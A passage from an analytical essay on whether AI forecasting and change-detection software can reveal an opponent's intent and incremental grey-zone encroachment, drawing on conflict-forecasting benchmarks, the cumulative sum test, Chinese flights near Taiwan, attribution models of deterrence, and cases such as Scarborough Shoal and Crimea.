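The true purpose of an act seldom becomes known, so the closest evidence of how accurately software infers intent comes from systems that forecast events. The best known for armed conflict is *VIEWS*, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. Each month it predicts how many people will die in conflicts involving a state, up to 36 months ahead.

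*The Currents of Conflict* (2025) presents a model that forecasts violence using only past patterns of violence. Only the best combination of VIEWS models did better over 36 months, and only marginally. The paper reports an AUC of 0.93, which is the chance that the model ranks a random violent case above a random peaceful one. Its average precision, roughly the share of alarms that prove right as one works down the ranking, was only 0.27. Most places are peaceful most of the time, which explains both the gap between these scores and Osk's false flags. The model's success with past violence alone also suggests that much of the skill in such forecasts comes from predicting that wars will continue.

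For the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 grid squares, but only 7 squares reached that level. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) describes the forecast as close to a blurred copy of the previous year. This is a single example from researchers promoting a competing model, which predicted 8 squares.

New outbreaks are harder to predict. Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, fed the topics of more than four million newspaper articles into a forecasting model because outbreaks in peaceful countries are so rare that little else gives warning of them. Hegre et al. (2020) report changes to VIEWS that improved its forecasts of onsets, but the system still adjusts to events as they happen. In late 2025, its projected death toll for Sudan in 2026 more than doubled within a month, and PRIO (2025)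 noted that the forecasts tend to be conservative. A reef with no history of gunfire is also a hard case, because an incident such as a fishing boat scraping a supply vessel doesn't show up in data on deaths.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models can also read the news, and they have improved quickly. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tested GPT-4, an old model even then, by asking whether conflict in a country would escalate, de-escalate, stay stable or be absent in the coming month. Its accuracy ranged from 17% for Somalia to 75% for Sudan. The Sudan result is worse than it looks, because precision averaged over the four labels was exactly a quarter of the accuracy, which is what a model scores by giving the same label every month. For Somalia, accuracy rose from 17% to 83% when the researchers derived the label from the model's own estimate of deaths instead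 of asking for it directly. Wording also mattered in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), where models given the same news articles forecast worse if the prompt framed the task as a story.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots trailed the professional forecasters of the website Metaculus in every quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though in one quarter the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, also found that superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy, were modestly ahead of the models in October 2025. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

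By July 2026 the gap had closed on ForecastBench, the test Bastani and colleagues reported on. Some of its questions come from data series, including counts of violent events, and others from prediction markets. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between the system's accuracy and the superforecasters'. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) counted AI agents in five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament, having written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the standings are public. Hindustan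 Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that in September an AI won the tournament for the first time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but its objections are specific. The human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters usually work in teams and revise their forecasts. Many questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are nothing like a novel crisis. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, which is close to copying them. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, adds that by August, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the market price it received,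 and neither had the superforecasters.

Even so, AI now forecasts ordinary public questions about as well as the best people. For Osk, the more serious worry is copying from market prices. A secret incident at a reef has no market price, so a system that relies on prices would lose much of its information there.

A successful forecast from the Iran war calls for similar caution. On 19 February 2026 an AI system called Vico gave an 89% chance of American action against Iran by 31 March. The attack came nine days later, on 28 February, though *Hány menekült jön, hol lesz háború?* (Bedő, 2026) describes the warning as a month and a half. One correct forecast is also weak evidence of skill. Compared with a guess of 50%, it favours Vico by a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and journalists seldom write about forecasts that fail.

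### Events and purposes

Some of this skill should carry over to inferring intent. To forecast whether Verrin will fire on an Osk ship by December, a system has to weigh Verrin's record, statements and movements, much as an analyst would to judge Verrin's intentions. But a forecast can be right about an event without showing the reason for it. Suppose an aid correctly gives a 70% chance that Verrin's cutters will come inside four miles. They may come because Verrin wants the reef, or because it fears that Osk is about to build a missile base there. Osk should stand firm in the first case and offer reassurance in the second, but the forecast does not help it choose between them.

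Forecasters in a tournament are also given the questions to answer. Blum and Paté-Cornell point out that an American army analysis of July 1941 listed the places Japan might try to seize and did not include Hawaii. An aid that estimated probabilities only for the places on that list would have given no warning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, however accurate its estimates were.

Tournament forecasters also rarely affect the outcome, whereas Osk will act on its forecast and Verrin will react. Osk therefore needs a conditional forecast of what happens if it takes a given step. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts conditional questions first among the things that AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that states at war deliberately manipulate the risk they share, so market probabilities based on their signals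 can be useless.

### Keeping rival explanations open

The case for using aids anyway is that they could help with work that Jervis recommended but busy staffs seldom find time for. He advised decision-makers to work out before events what evidence would count for and against their beliefs, so that they would know when to be surprised. An aid could list several explanations for the cutters and state what each predicts for the coming week. If the cutters are surveying, they should leave when the chart is finished, and if they are preparing a blockade, tankers should appear. Osk may never be able to check a claim about the cutters' purpose, but it can check forecasts of events, which AI is now good at making.

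Aids could also search for evidence against the prevailing view. Jervis wanted devil's advocates, and suggested that the attack on Pearl Harbor might have been less of a surprise if someone in 1941 had been assigned to prove that it would happen. In 1962 several ships with unusually large hatches sailed for Cuba riding high in the water, which meant a bulky but light cargo, most probably missiles. Jervis thought that only someone trying to show that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice this. Software could run that kind of search every night for a dozen explanations. These should include harmless ones, unlike the KGB's RYAN programme of the 1980s, which looked for signs of a Western nuclear attack.

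Jervis admitted that devil's advocates use up resources and cause dissension, and thought they work better when they believe their own case. Software can play the role with fewer resources, but a commander can ignore it more easily than a determined officer. It would also be wise to keep the software's arguments for a position separate from its probability estimates, because models forecast less accurately when the prompt tells a story.

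Software has a clearer advantage when evidence arrives gradually, as it does when an opponent advances a mile at a time. Jervis argued that people more easily keep their view when the facts that contradict it arrive one by one, because each is small enough to dismiss. Bayesian updating gives the same result whether the evidence arrives in one morning or over a year, provided that the software keeps all of it and the likelihoods are right.

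An aid can also give probabilities that people can check. It is calibrated if events it rates at 20% happen about 20% of the time, and Osk could test this on hundreds of small predictions without ever learning what Verrin wanted. The display could then show how the probability of an attack depends on the prior. After the flag on the exercise, an officer who started at 1% should put the chance of an attack at 15%, while one who started at 5% should put it at almost 50%. The admiral would see that the two officers interpret the ships' behavior the same way but started with different views of how likely Verrin was to attack.

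## Can AI detect a campaign of small steps?

Software can detect a campaign of small steps if it adds the steps up and compares the total with a baseline that the campaign cannot shift. An aid that judges each incident alone will usually miss it, because the opponent keeps each step too small to set off an alarm. Osk's watch officers could examine every Verrin boat near the reef, correctly find each one unremarkable, and still not notice that the number of boats has doubled in a year.

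### The cumulative sum test

Suppose Verrin's boats come inside the twelve-mile line ten times a week on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so about two-thirds of weeks have between 7 and 13 incursions. Verrin then raises the average to 13. Osk's simplest alarm sounds when a single week reaches 19 incursions. That almost never happened under the old average, and under the new one it has only about a 2% chance each week, so Osk would wait 44 weeks on average for the alarm.

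The cumulative sum test keeps a running total instead. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and physicists now use it to monitor quantum sensors. The running total after week *t* is

S(t) = the larger of 0 and S(t − 1) + x(t) − m − k

Here *x(t)* is the number of incursions in week *t*, *S(t − 1)* is the total from the week before, and *m* is the normal weekly average, which is 10. The allowance *k* comes off every week so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. Because the total can't go below zero, a quiet spell earns Verrin no credit against a later increase. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a chosen level, *h*. Engineers often set *k* at half a standard deviation, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), which makes it 1.5 for Osk. If *h* is 12, eight weeks after the increase might look like this:

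| Week | Incursions | Added to the total (incursions − 11.5) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 14 | +2.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 16 | +4.5 | 10 |
| 7 | 13 | +1.5 | 11.5 |
| 8 | 14 | +2.5 | 14 (alarm) |

No week came close to 19. An average week now adds 1.5 to the total, so the test takes about eight weeks to raise an alarm.

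The test is closely related to Bayesian updating. A week with 13 incursions is only about 1.65 times as likely under the new average as under the old one, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the likelihood ratios for eight such weeks multiply to about 55. If weekly counts follow a bell curve, *S* is three times the natural logarithm of the combined ratio, so the alarm level of 12 corresponds to a ratio of about 55. This ratio slightly overstates the evidence, because the test in effect picks the starting week that makes the increase look strongest.

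*Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025) points out that the test also gives a good estimate of when the change happened. In the table, *S* was last at zero in week 2, so the best estimate is that the rise began in week 3. It began in week 1, but even with a rough date, Osk's analysts know where to look for a new order or commander.

This comparison is a little unfair to the single-week alarm, which gives fewer false alarms. If Verrin's behaviour did not change, the single-week alarm would sound by chance about once in 14 years, and the cumulative test about once in six and a half. If Osk lowered the single-week alarm's threshold to just over 18, the two would give equally many false alarms, and the single-week alarm would take about 25 weeks to detect the increase. The cumulative test would still be three times as fast. The statistician Gary Lorden showed that,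 for a given limit on false alarms, the cumulative test has the shortest average delay in the worst case.

That result assumes that the weeks are independent and that Osk knows the averages before and after the change. A fishing season would violate both assumptions. The test is also slow when the change is smaller than the allowance. If Verrin went from 10 incursions a week to 11, an average week would lower the total, and Osk would wait about a year for the alarm. *An CUSUM Test with Observation-Adjusted Control Limits in Change Detection* (2023) identifies the same weakness and proposes an alarm level that falls as the recent average rises. An alarm shows only that more boats are coming, so if real campaigns are rare, most alarms will still have innocent causes.

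### When the baseline moves

Everything above depends on *m* staying at 10. Designers often let software relearn what is normal from recent data, because traffic changes as fish move and ferry companies open new routes. An aid that still used the traffic of ten years ago as its baseline would raise alarms constantly.

Suppose Osk's aid uses the average of the previous four weeks as *m*, and Verrin goes from 10 incursions a week to exactly 13 every week. In the first week the total rises to 1.5. In the second week *m* rises to 10.75, so the total reaches only 2.25. It stays there for a week, then falls to zero by the fifth week, when *m* reaches 13. Verrin can now go to 16. If it raises the weekly number by three each quarter, it will reach 22 within a year, and the total will never go above 2.25. With *m* fixed at 10, the same test would have raised an alarm during the first of those steps.

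Averaging over a longer period helps. If *m* were the average of the past 52 weeks, the test would raise an alarm about ten weeks after the first step, almost as soon as with a fixed baseline. But a ten-year campaign could still shift a one-year average gradually enough to avoid an alarm, and a longer averaging period would also make the aid keep raising alarms for longer about a harmless new ferry.

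Machine-learning researchers call a change in incoming data "drift" and mostly treat it as something to adapt to, since a spam filter that never learned about new kinds of spam would soon be useless. Security researchers study drift that someone causes on purpose, which they call "poisoning." In experiments on software that detects intruders on computer networks, attackers who added a little odd traffic at a time shifted the learned baseline until it covered an attack that would have stood out at the start. This is harder when the attacker supplies only a small share of the training data. Osk has little of that protection at the reef, because nearly all its data on Verrin's boats comes from what Verrin chooses to do with them.

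One remedy is to keep two baselines, one recent and one frozen, and have a person investigate when they diverge. Someone must still decide what to do after the alarm. If Verrin keeps sending 13 boats, the total against the frozen baseline will keep rising and the alarm will never stop, which makes it useless. Eventually somebody will set *m* to 13, which records 13 as normal. This looks like routine maintenance, so a technician may well do it without asking anyone, but it is a decision about how much encroachment Osk will accept.

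The baseline can also become inaccurate without any change in Verrin's behaviour. If Osk installs a new image-recognition model that finds 30% more boats, the count rises from 10 to 13 and the test triggers an alarm about eight weeks later.

### Chinese military flights near Taiwan

Taiwan's defence ministry has published counts of Chinese military aircraft since September 2020, which makes it possible to look for both effects in a real case. The most consistent count covers aircraft entering the island's air defence identification zone, an area outside its territorial airspace where Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft. In practice the ministry counts only aircraft that cross the median line, an informal boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait, or fly around its ends. An American general drew the line in the 1950s, and Beijing has never officially accepted it.

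*2022 in ADIZ Violations* (Lewis, 2023) reports 972 aircraft in the zone in 2021, the first full year of data, and 1,737 in 2022. *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan’s Airspace 2024* (Ma and Tang, 2025) gives 1,703 for 2023 and 3,070 for 2024. *Tracking China’s Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) gives 3,764 for 2025. The latest monthly figure, from *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026), is 202 for November 2026. The last two columns below compare each monthly average with a fixed baseline and with one that moves every year.

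| Period | Aircraft entering the zone per month | Multiple of the 2021 average | Multiple of the previous year's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 81 | 1.0 | – |
| 2022 | 145 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2023 | 142 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 256 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 2025 | 314 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| November 2026 | 202 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

Judging single days would have been a poor way to follow this rise. 2021 had the fewest flights of any year in the table, but 56 aircraft entered the zone on 4 October that year. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) still listed that as the daily record in its data to September 2024. An alarm set above 56 would not have gone off for almost three years. Ma and Tang use a more sensible level of 30 aircraft, at which each of Taiwan's five fighter wings would have to send up six. The number of days that reached this level rose only from 28 in 2023 to 32 in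 2024, while the yearly total rose by 80%. Most of the increase came from extra flights on ordinary days.

The cumulative test does better. With *m* at 81 and *k* at 40 for illustration, an average month in 2023 adds 21 to the total, so the total keeps climbing that year even though a comparison with the previous year shows no change. An average month in 2025 adds 193. Even January 2026, when 166 aircraft entered the zone, adds 45. Daily counts would need more care, because flights come in bursts and the days are far from independent. In November 2026, four days with joint air and naval patrols accounted for 37% of the month's flights.

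A moving baseline has the same effect here, but less completely than at the reef. An aid that treated the previous year as normal would have flagged the jumps of 2022 and 2024 because they were so large, but it would not have flagged 2023. It would rate November 2026 as unusually quiet, while an aid with a fixed baseline would rate the same month at two and a half times normal. Both ratings are correct, and they serve different purposes. The first helps a diplomat judge whether Beijing has eased off since last year, and the second helps anyone asking whether the old limits have returned.

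People's baselines also shift. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, recalls that incursions by some 36 Chinese fighters were shocking news in September 2020. Lewis used data from 2020 and 2021 to classify days as routine (up to five aircraft), assertive (six to nine) or reactionary (ten or more), the last usually a response to some political event. By 2022 the average day had moved from routine to assertive. In 2025 the average was just over ten aircraft a day, which is reactionary on Lewis's scale. The scale still works well for measuring how much activity has changed, but it no longer explains a given day's flights.

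A lull can distort the baseline in the other direction. The Air University's *Less Politics, More Military* gives 72 flights for January 2024 and 248 for January 2025. The 2025 figure is more than three times the 2024 figure, but only 1.8 times the 141 flights of January 2022. Taiwan held a presidential election in January 2024, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks Beijing probably cut back to avoid accusations of intimidating voters. Software trained on that winter would have treated the return to earlier levels as an escalation.

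A change in how events are counted can look like a change in behaviour, as with Osk's new image-recognition model. A series in the Taipei Times (2026) rises from 1,738 sorties in 2022 to 4,734 in 2023, but it appears to switch in 2023 from counting aircraft inside the zone to counting all aircraft detected around Taiwan. Entries into the zone fell slightly that year, so a cumulative test on the series would have raised an alarm because of a change in definition. The ministry has also changed what its reports include several times, and Lewis and Brown warn in *Taiwan ADIZ Violations Database* that the reports cover only what the ministry chooses to share.

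The crossings of the median line are harder to reconcile with the view that better statistics would have helped. Focus Taiwan's *Chinese warplanes make most median line crossings in 30 years* (2020) reports that in October 2020 Taiwan's defence minister counted 49 crossings so far that year, the most in any year since 1990. The baseline was so low that a cumulative test would probably have raised an alarm. Then the crossings became rare again. VOA reports only 23 from September 2020 to the end of July 2022, about one a month, and by then many officials might have dismissed the alarm. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and Lewis counted 302 crossings in that month alone, an increase that was obvious without software. Crossings have continued, with 137 in November 2026, about six times as many in one month as in the nearly two years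 before the visit. Taiwan could see that the threshold was gone, but these counts don't show whether seeing it made any difference.

### Choosing what to count

A test that counted only flights would show a sharp drop in Chinese pressure on Taiwan in 2026, but coast guard patrols increased as the flights declined, Zhang (2026) reports in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*. Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University, counted 2,264 sorties around the island from January to October, about half as many as a year earlier. The decline may reflect restraint. In June, however, flights fell from 274 to 208 while Taiwan Security Monitor recorded at least 11 coast guard incursions, more than double any earlier month of the year. In one, four cutters approached in single file with their transponders off. Connell and Walberg (2026), in *Strait Snapshot,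 January 2026 Update*, had already warned analysts not to mistake a drop in one kind of activity for a drop in overall pressure.

The same problem arises within a single count. Over the first two years of Taiwan's data, NIDS found that patrol and early-warning aircraft entered the zone at a steady rate of about 27 a month. Fighter and bomber entries jumped to 160 in October 2021 and 422 in August 2022. Someone who tracked only the patrol aircraft would have missed both increases.

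Osk could run a separate test for each kind of activity, but the false alarms would add up. If each test gives a false alarm every six and a half years, ten independent tests will together produce one about every eight months. Osk could compensate by raising *h* on each test and accepting slower detection. It could also run a mirror-image test that accumulates shortfalls below the baseline to detect when Verrin is pulling back, which matters if Osk wants to reward restraint.

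Some steps are new kinds of action rather than more of an existing kind. Focus Taiwan's *In apparent 1st, PLA chopper crosses Taiwan Strait median line* (2026) reports that in July a Chinese military helicopter crossed the line, which an expert thought had not happened before. In the flight count, it is just one more aircraft in a year with fewer of them. Nearly all the steps in Verrin's campaign at the reef, from the first cutter to the buoy, are new in this way, so no single series shows much. A cumulative test on buoys, for example, would have only one buoy to count.

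A language model could add to a method from 1954 by putting different kinds of events from the incident reports on one timeline that an analyst can check. But to combine the events into a single total, someone must decide how much a buoy counts relative to a fishing boat. Osk's officials could reasonably disagree about that, and a model that supplied the weights unasked would be making a political judgement. The weights would also have to stay the same from year to year, or changes in the software would change the total.

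### An opponent who knows about the alarm

So far Verrin has acted as if it did not know about Osk's software. Once it learns what triggers the software's alarm, it can adapt. Computer scientists call this strategic classification, in which people who know the rule used to classify them change their behaviour to get a better result. Loan applicants do this when they learn what raises a credit score.

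If the alarm sounds at 19 incursions in a week and Verrin knows it, Verrin can send 18 every week, eight more than the old average, without setting it off. To stay below the threshold of a cumulative test indefinitely, Verrin has to average no more than 11.5 a week, only 1.5 above the old average, even if it knows the formula and controls its boats perfectly. Osk can therefore publish the test and still know roughly the most it could lose unnoticed.

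If Verrin adapts to the alarm by sending fewer boats, the alarm has worked. Adaptation is a problem for Osk when the alarm depends on a sign that Verrin can remove while still sending boats, such as a switched-off transponder. A designer who expects Verrin to adapt can compensate by lowering the threshold. If Verrin would readily hold back four boats a week to avoid an alarm at 19, Osk could set the alarm at 15. But this would also affect innocent fishermen, who used to bring the count to 16 in a good week and would now set off the alarm.

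An opponent can also set off an alarm so often that the defender can no longer afford to respond. Taiwan's experience shows how expensive responding can be, whether or not Beijing planned it that way. By October 2020, Taiwan's air force and navy had spent more than NT$30 billion, or 8.7% of the defence ministry's budget, on intercepting and monitoring Chinese flights. In March 2021, the Foreign Policy Research Institute reports, the ministry stopped sending up fighters for every flight and began tracking them with ground-based missiles. It still counted every flight but launched fighters for only some, which is probably the best a smaller air force could do.

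Osk can use an inspection game to work out how often it needs to send a cutter. Game theorists developed these games during the Cold War to study arms-control inspectors who couldn't visit every site. Suppose Verrin gains 1 from an advance that Osk doesn't check, loses 4 from one that Osk catches, and gets nothing if it stays away. If Osk checks with probability *p*, Verrin's expected gain from an advance is (1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 1 − 5*p*. This is negative once *p* is above 20%, so Osk can deter Verrin by checking slightly more than one approach in five, as long as Verrin can't predict which.

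Osk will be tempted to check less. Suppose each check is a loss of 1 for Osk but prevents a loss of 10 if Verrin is advancing. A check is then worthwhile only if the chance of an advance is at least 10%, and after a quiet month the chance will seem lower. If neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the game has an equilibrium in which Osk checks 20% of the time and Verrin advances 10% of the time. Doubling Verrin's punishment to 8 reduces Osk's equilibrium rate of checking to about 11% but leaves Verrin's rate of advance unchanged. But if Osk can commit to checking slightly more often than its equilibrium rate, and Verrin believes it, Verrin has no reason to advance. Software is good at this because it can choose nights at random and keep to the rate after a quiet month, provided nobody lowers the rate to save fuel.

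Punishment in the grey zone is usually small. If Verrin would lose only a quarter as much from being caught as it would gain from going undetected, Osk has to check more than 80% of approaches to deter it, and if Verrin would lose nothing, no amount of checking is enough.

The alarm level can be fixed and public, secret, or random. Verrin's captains can deliberately stay within the limit only if it is public, but publishing it also shows them how far they can go. Secrecy hides this for a while, but every visible response reveals some of it, and a probe may be worthwhile for that information alone. A secret level also cannot deter anyone who doesn't suspect that it exists.

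Suppose Osk instead draws a new level each week, anywhere from 13 to 19 with equal probability. Sixteen boats then have an even chance of setting off the alarm, and each extra boat adds about 17 percentage points. Verrin can't count on staying just below the level, and it learns little from any one response. But Osk treats identical weeks differently, which is hard to explain to allies or to a court. Verrin may also mistake a randomly triggered response for a deliberate signal.

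Osk can keep the twelve-mile line and its promised response public and fixed, so that Verrin knows what to avoid, and still randomise which boats its cutters inspect.

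## Does seeing the small steps strengthen deterrence?

Seeing an opponent's small steps strengthens deterrence only if the opponent expects to lose something by being seen. Osk's aid may record every boat and buoy at the reef, but Verrin's government will hold back only if it thinks the record will lead to a response it wants to avoid. In several real cases the defender saw the step, knew who had taken it and lost ground anyway.

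### What deterrence by detection assumes

The argument that watching deters aggression is called deterrence by detection, after a proposal from CSBA, a Washington defence think tank. In *Deterrence by Detection*, Mahnken, Sharp and Kim (2020) proposed keeping 92 large surveillance drones over six areas, including the Taiwan Strait and the Black Sea. They argued that China and Russia would be less likely to grab something if they knew that others were watching constantly and could publicise what they did. The drones would be deliberately easy to spot, and software would pick out what matters in the images. The United States already had the drones or was buying them, so the proposal would need no new money to cover running costs of about $1.4 billion a year.

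Watching could deter by giving the defender time to move forces in before a fait accompli is complete, or by letting the defender expose the act and damage the opponent's reputation. Either way, Osk has to see the boat, work out who sent it, have evidence it can show to others, and be willing to respond. Verrin also has to expect all of this before it sends the boat.

Because each of these depends on the one before, their probabilities multiply. Suppose Osk sees 90% of approaches, identifies the sender in 80% of those, has evidence it can show in 80% of the cases that remain, and then responds 30% of the time. Verrin then faces a response to about 17% of its approaches. That is too low to deter it, because in the inspection game at the reef, Verrin stayed away only once its chance of being punished passed 20%. Sensors that caught every approach would raise the figure only to 19%. If Osk kept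 its current sensors but responded 40% of the time, the figure would rise to 23%, and Verrin would stay away.

Mahnken and colleagues argue that detection doesn't have to be certain, only likely enough to make the opponent doubt its chances. The arithmetic supports them when the response is reliable. If Osk always responded, it would need to see only about a third of Verrin's approaches to deter them. In practice, though, the chances of detection and response aren't independent, because clear video may make a cabinet more willing to act. Verrin will also act on its own estimate of those chances, which could be far off.

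The historical examples in the proposal support it less than they seem to. In 1962 the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the Soviet Union removed them, but Washington had also blockaded the island and prepared to invade it. In June 2019 the United States released footage to show that Iran was behind attacks on tankers in the Gulf of Oman. A week later Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, much like those in the proposal. Mahnken and colleagues say that an attack on a drone would itself be evidence of aggressive intent. Washington had that evidence in this case, but President Trump approved air strikes in response and then called them off.

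### When several countries could be responsible

Identifying the sender is harder when there is more than one suspect. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky built a mathematical model of this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). They had cyberattacks in mind, but the model applies equally well to a damaged cable.

In the model, chance gives an opportunity to at most one of several possible attackers, who uses it if the gain is larger than the added risk of punishment. The defender doesn't see who acted, but it receives a signal, such as a ship's track near the break, and knows how often each attacker would produce that signal. It uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each suspect is to be guilty. Punishing a guilty suspect brings the defender a benefit of *y*, and punishing an innocent one brings *y* − 1, which is a loss. The defender therefore benefits from punishing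 a suspect only if the probability of guilt is above 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, it has to be more than 75% sure.

The main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. Suppose Verrin and a third country, Tarn, each get ten chances a year to damage Osk's cable. Osk notices every break, and the traces on the seabed point to the right country 80% of the time and to the other one 20%. At first, each country takes only the five chances valuable enough to be worth a punishment. Of the breaks that look like Tarn's, four are Tarn's and one is Verrin's, so Osk is 80% sure that Tarn is responsible and punishes it.

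Then Verrin starts taking all ten of its chances. Two of its attacks now look like Tarn's, as do four of Tarn's own, so when an attack looks like Tarn's, Osk is only 67% sure that it is, and doesn't punish Tarn. Tarn can now safely take some of its less valuable chances. Its attacks rise until Osk is once again just sure enough to punish it some of the time, which happens at 7.5 attacks a year. Verrin's five extra attacks have led to two and a half extra attacks by Tarn.

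Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender who concentrates on its worst enemy encourages everyone else to attack. Attackers can also deliberately create confusion about who is responsible. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence routed its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. In the model, the most attractive country to imitate is an aggressive one whose attacks are easy to identify. If Osk trains its aid mostly on Verrin's habits, Tarn would benefit from copying them.

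Fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence in this model. In one example, North Korea is the only possible attacker, and the United States retaliates if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked. The United States gets a warning after 75% of attacks, and also 25% of the time when nothing has happened. North Korea gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation, and it attacks at 25% of its opportunities. Halving the false alarms would cut that to about 14%, because each warning would be more convincing.

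More certainty can weaken deterrence. Suppose American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a third of the attacks they detect. Although they now know more, a warning without the code is weaker evidence than before, since a real attack might have contained it. The likelihood ratio of such a warning falls from 3 to 2, the United States becomes less willing to act on it, and North Korea's rate of attack rises from 25% to 33%. The same could happen to Osk if its aid began to supply video of ships dropping anchor on clear nights. Ministers would get used to having video and become less willing to act without it, so crews would learn to come in fog.

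Detecting more attacks can also backfire if it is hard to tell who launched them. In another of the paper's examples, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked, and it misses a third of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli, but so do half the Saudi ones. The other half are unmistakably Saudi. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%, so an attack that looks Israeli has a 76% chance of being Israeli, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

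Now Iran's sensors improve enough to detect every Israeli attack, but the attacks they used to miss look Saudi. At the old rates of attack, an attack that looks Saudi has only a 38% chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops punishing Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. With more Saudi attacks, one that looks Israeli has only a 62% chance of being Israeli, so Iran stops punishing Israel as well.

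If an aid detects more attacks and identifies the attackers just as well as before, deterrence improves. Osk should therefore ask what share of an aid's additional detections it can attribute. A network of cheap seabed microphones that records twice as many disturbances, most of them from unknown ships, could leave Osk less willing to punish anyone. The network might still be worth having, since Osk needs to know when to repair a cable. The backfiring examples prove only that better detection can weaken deterrence, and the paper doesn't estimate how often it does.

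In the model, the defender can do better by committing in advance to retaliate more readily than it would choose to at the time. After especially ambiguous signals, however, it may do best to commit to retaliating less readily. The model also assumes that a defender who is sure of the culprit wants to punish it, an assumption that failed at Scarborough Shoal and in Crimea.

### Scarborough Shoal and Crimea

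Scarborough Shoal is a ring of reef and rocks about 120 nautical miles west of the Philippine island of Luzon. China and the Philippines both claim it. On 8 April 2012 a Philippine navy aircraft spotted eight Chinese fishing boats in the lagoon. Two days later sailors from the navy's largest warship boarded the boats and found giant clams, coral and live sharks. Two Chinese government ships then moved between the warship and the fishing boats and prevented arrests.

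The Philippine government knew within hours who was there and what they were doing, and it had photographs. It replaced the warship with a coast guard vessel, partly to calm things down, while China sent more ships and held up imports of Philippine bananas. In June, after American mediation, the Philippine ships left. The Philippine government believed China had agreed to leave too, but China denied any such deal, and its ships took control of the lagoon entrance. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled that China had unlawfully stopped Filipinos from fishing there. China rejected the ruling, and in September 2025 it declared a nature reserve at the shoal.

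An aid might have helped in a few places, such as by warning Manila that sending a warship to arrest fishermen would let Beijing present itself as the calmer party, or that an unwritten promise to withdraw was a poor basis for leaving first. But Manila lost the shoal because it had few ships and was unsure of American support, and better surveillance would not have changed either of those.

Western governments partly failed to see Russia's first steps in Crimea. On 26 February 2014 Russia announced a sudden exercise involving about 150,000 troops elsewhere, which drew attention away from the peninsula. The next day armed men without insignia seized the Crimean parliament. Western intelligence agencies had given little warning. Mahnken and colleagues cite Russia's denials as an example of how governments hide their actions to delay a response.

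But the disguise didn't fool other governments for long. President Obama spoke of Russian military movements inside Ukraine on 28 February, and Secretary of State John Kerry called it an invasion two days later. Vladimir Putin still described the men as local self-defence forces on 4 March, and admitted only in April that Russian soldiers had been behind them. Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March, more than two weeks after the US had publicly blamed it.

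Two years after its security council met on 28 February, Kyiv published a transcript of the meeting. The acting defence minister told the council that the whole country could assemble about 5,000 soldiers fit for combat. The acting president, Oleksandr Turchynov, proposed martial law, and nobody else voted for it. The head of the security service reported that the Americans and Germans were asking Ukraine not to take any active steps, because they feared Putin would use such steps as a reason for a full invasion. An extra week's warning would have reached Kyiv while the previous president was losing power, so it is doubtful that anyone could have used it.

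Russia's denials may still have helped it, because even a denial that nobody believes gives governments that would rather not respond a reason to ask for more evidence. Software that identified the unmarked soldiers from their rifles and vehicles within an hour would remove that reason, but the governments would be just as reluctant to respond.

### Damaged cables in the Baltic

In October 2023, a Hong Kong-flagged ship's anchor tore open a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia, and ships have repeatedly damaged pipelines and cables in the Baltic since then. The surrounding governments are richer and better armed than Ukraine was in 2014 and have strong reasons to act, so these cases are a better test of whether detection itself helps.

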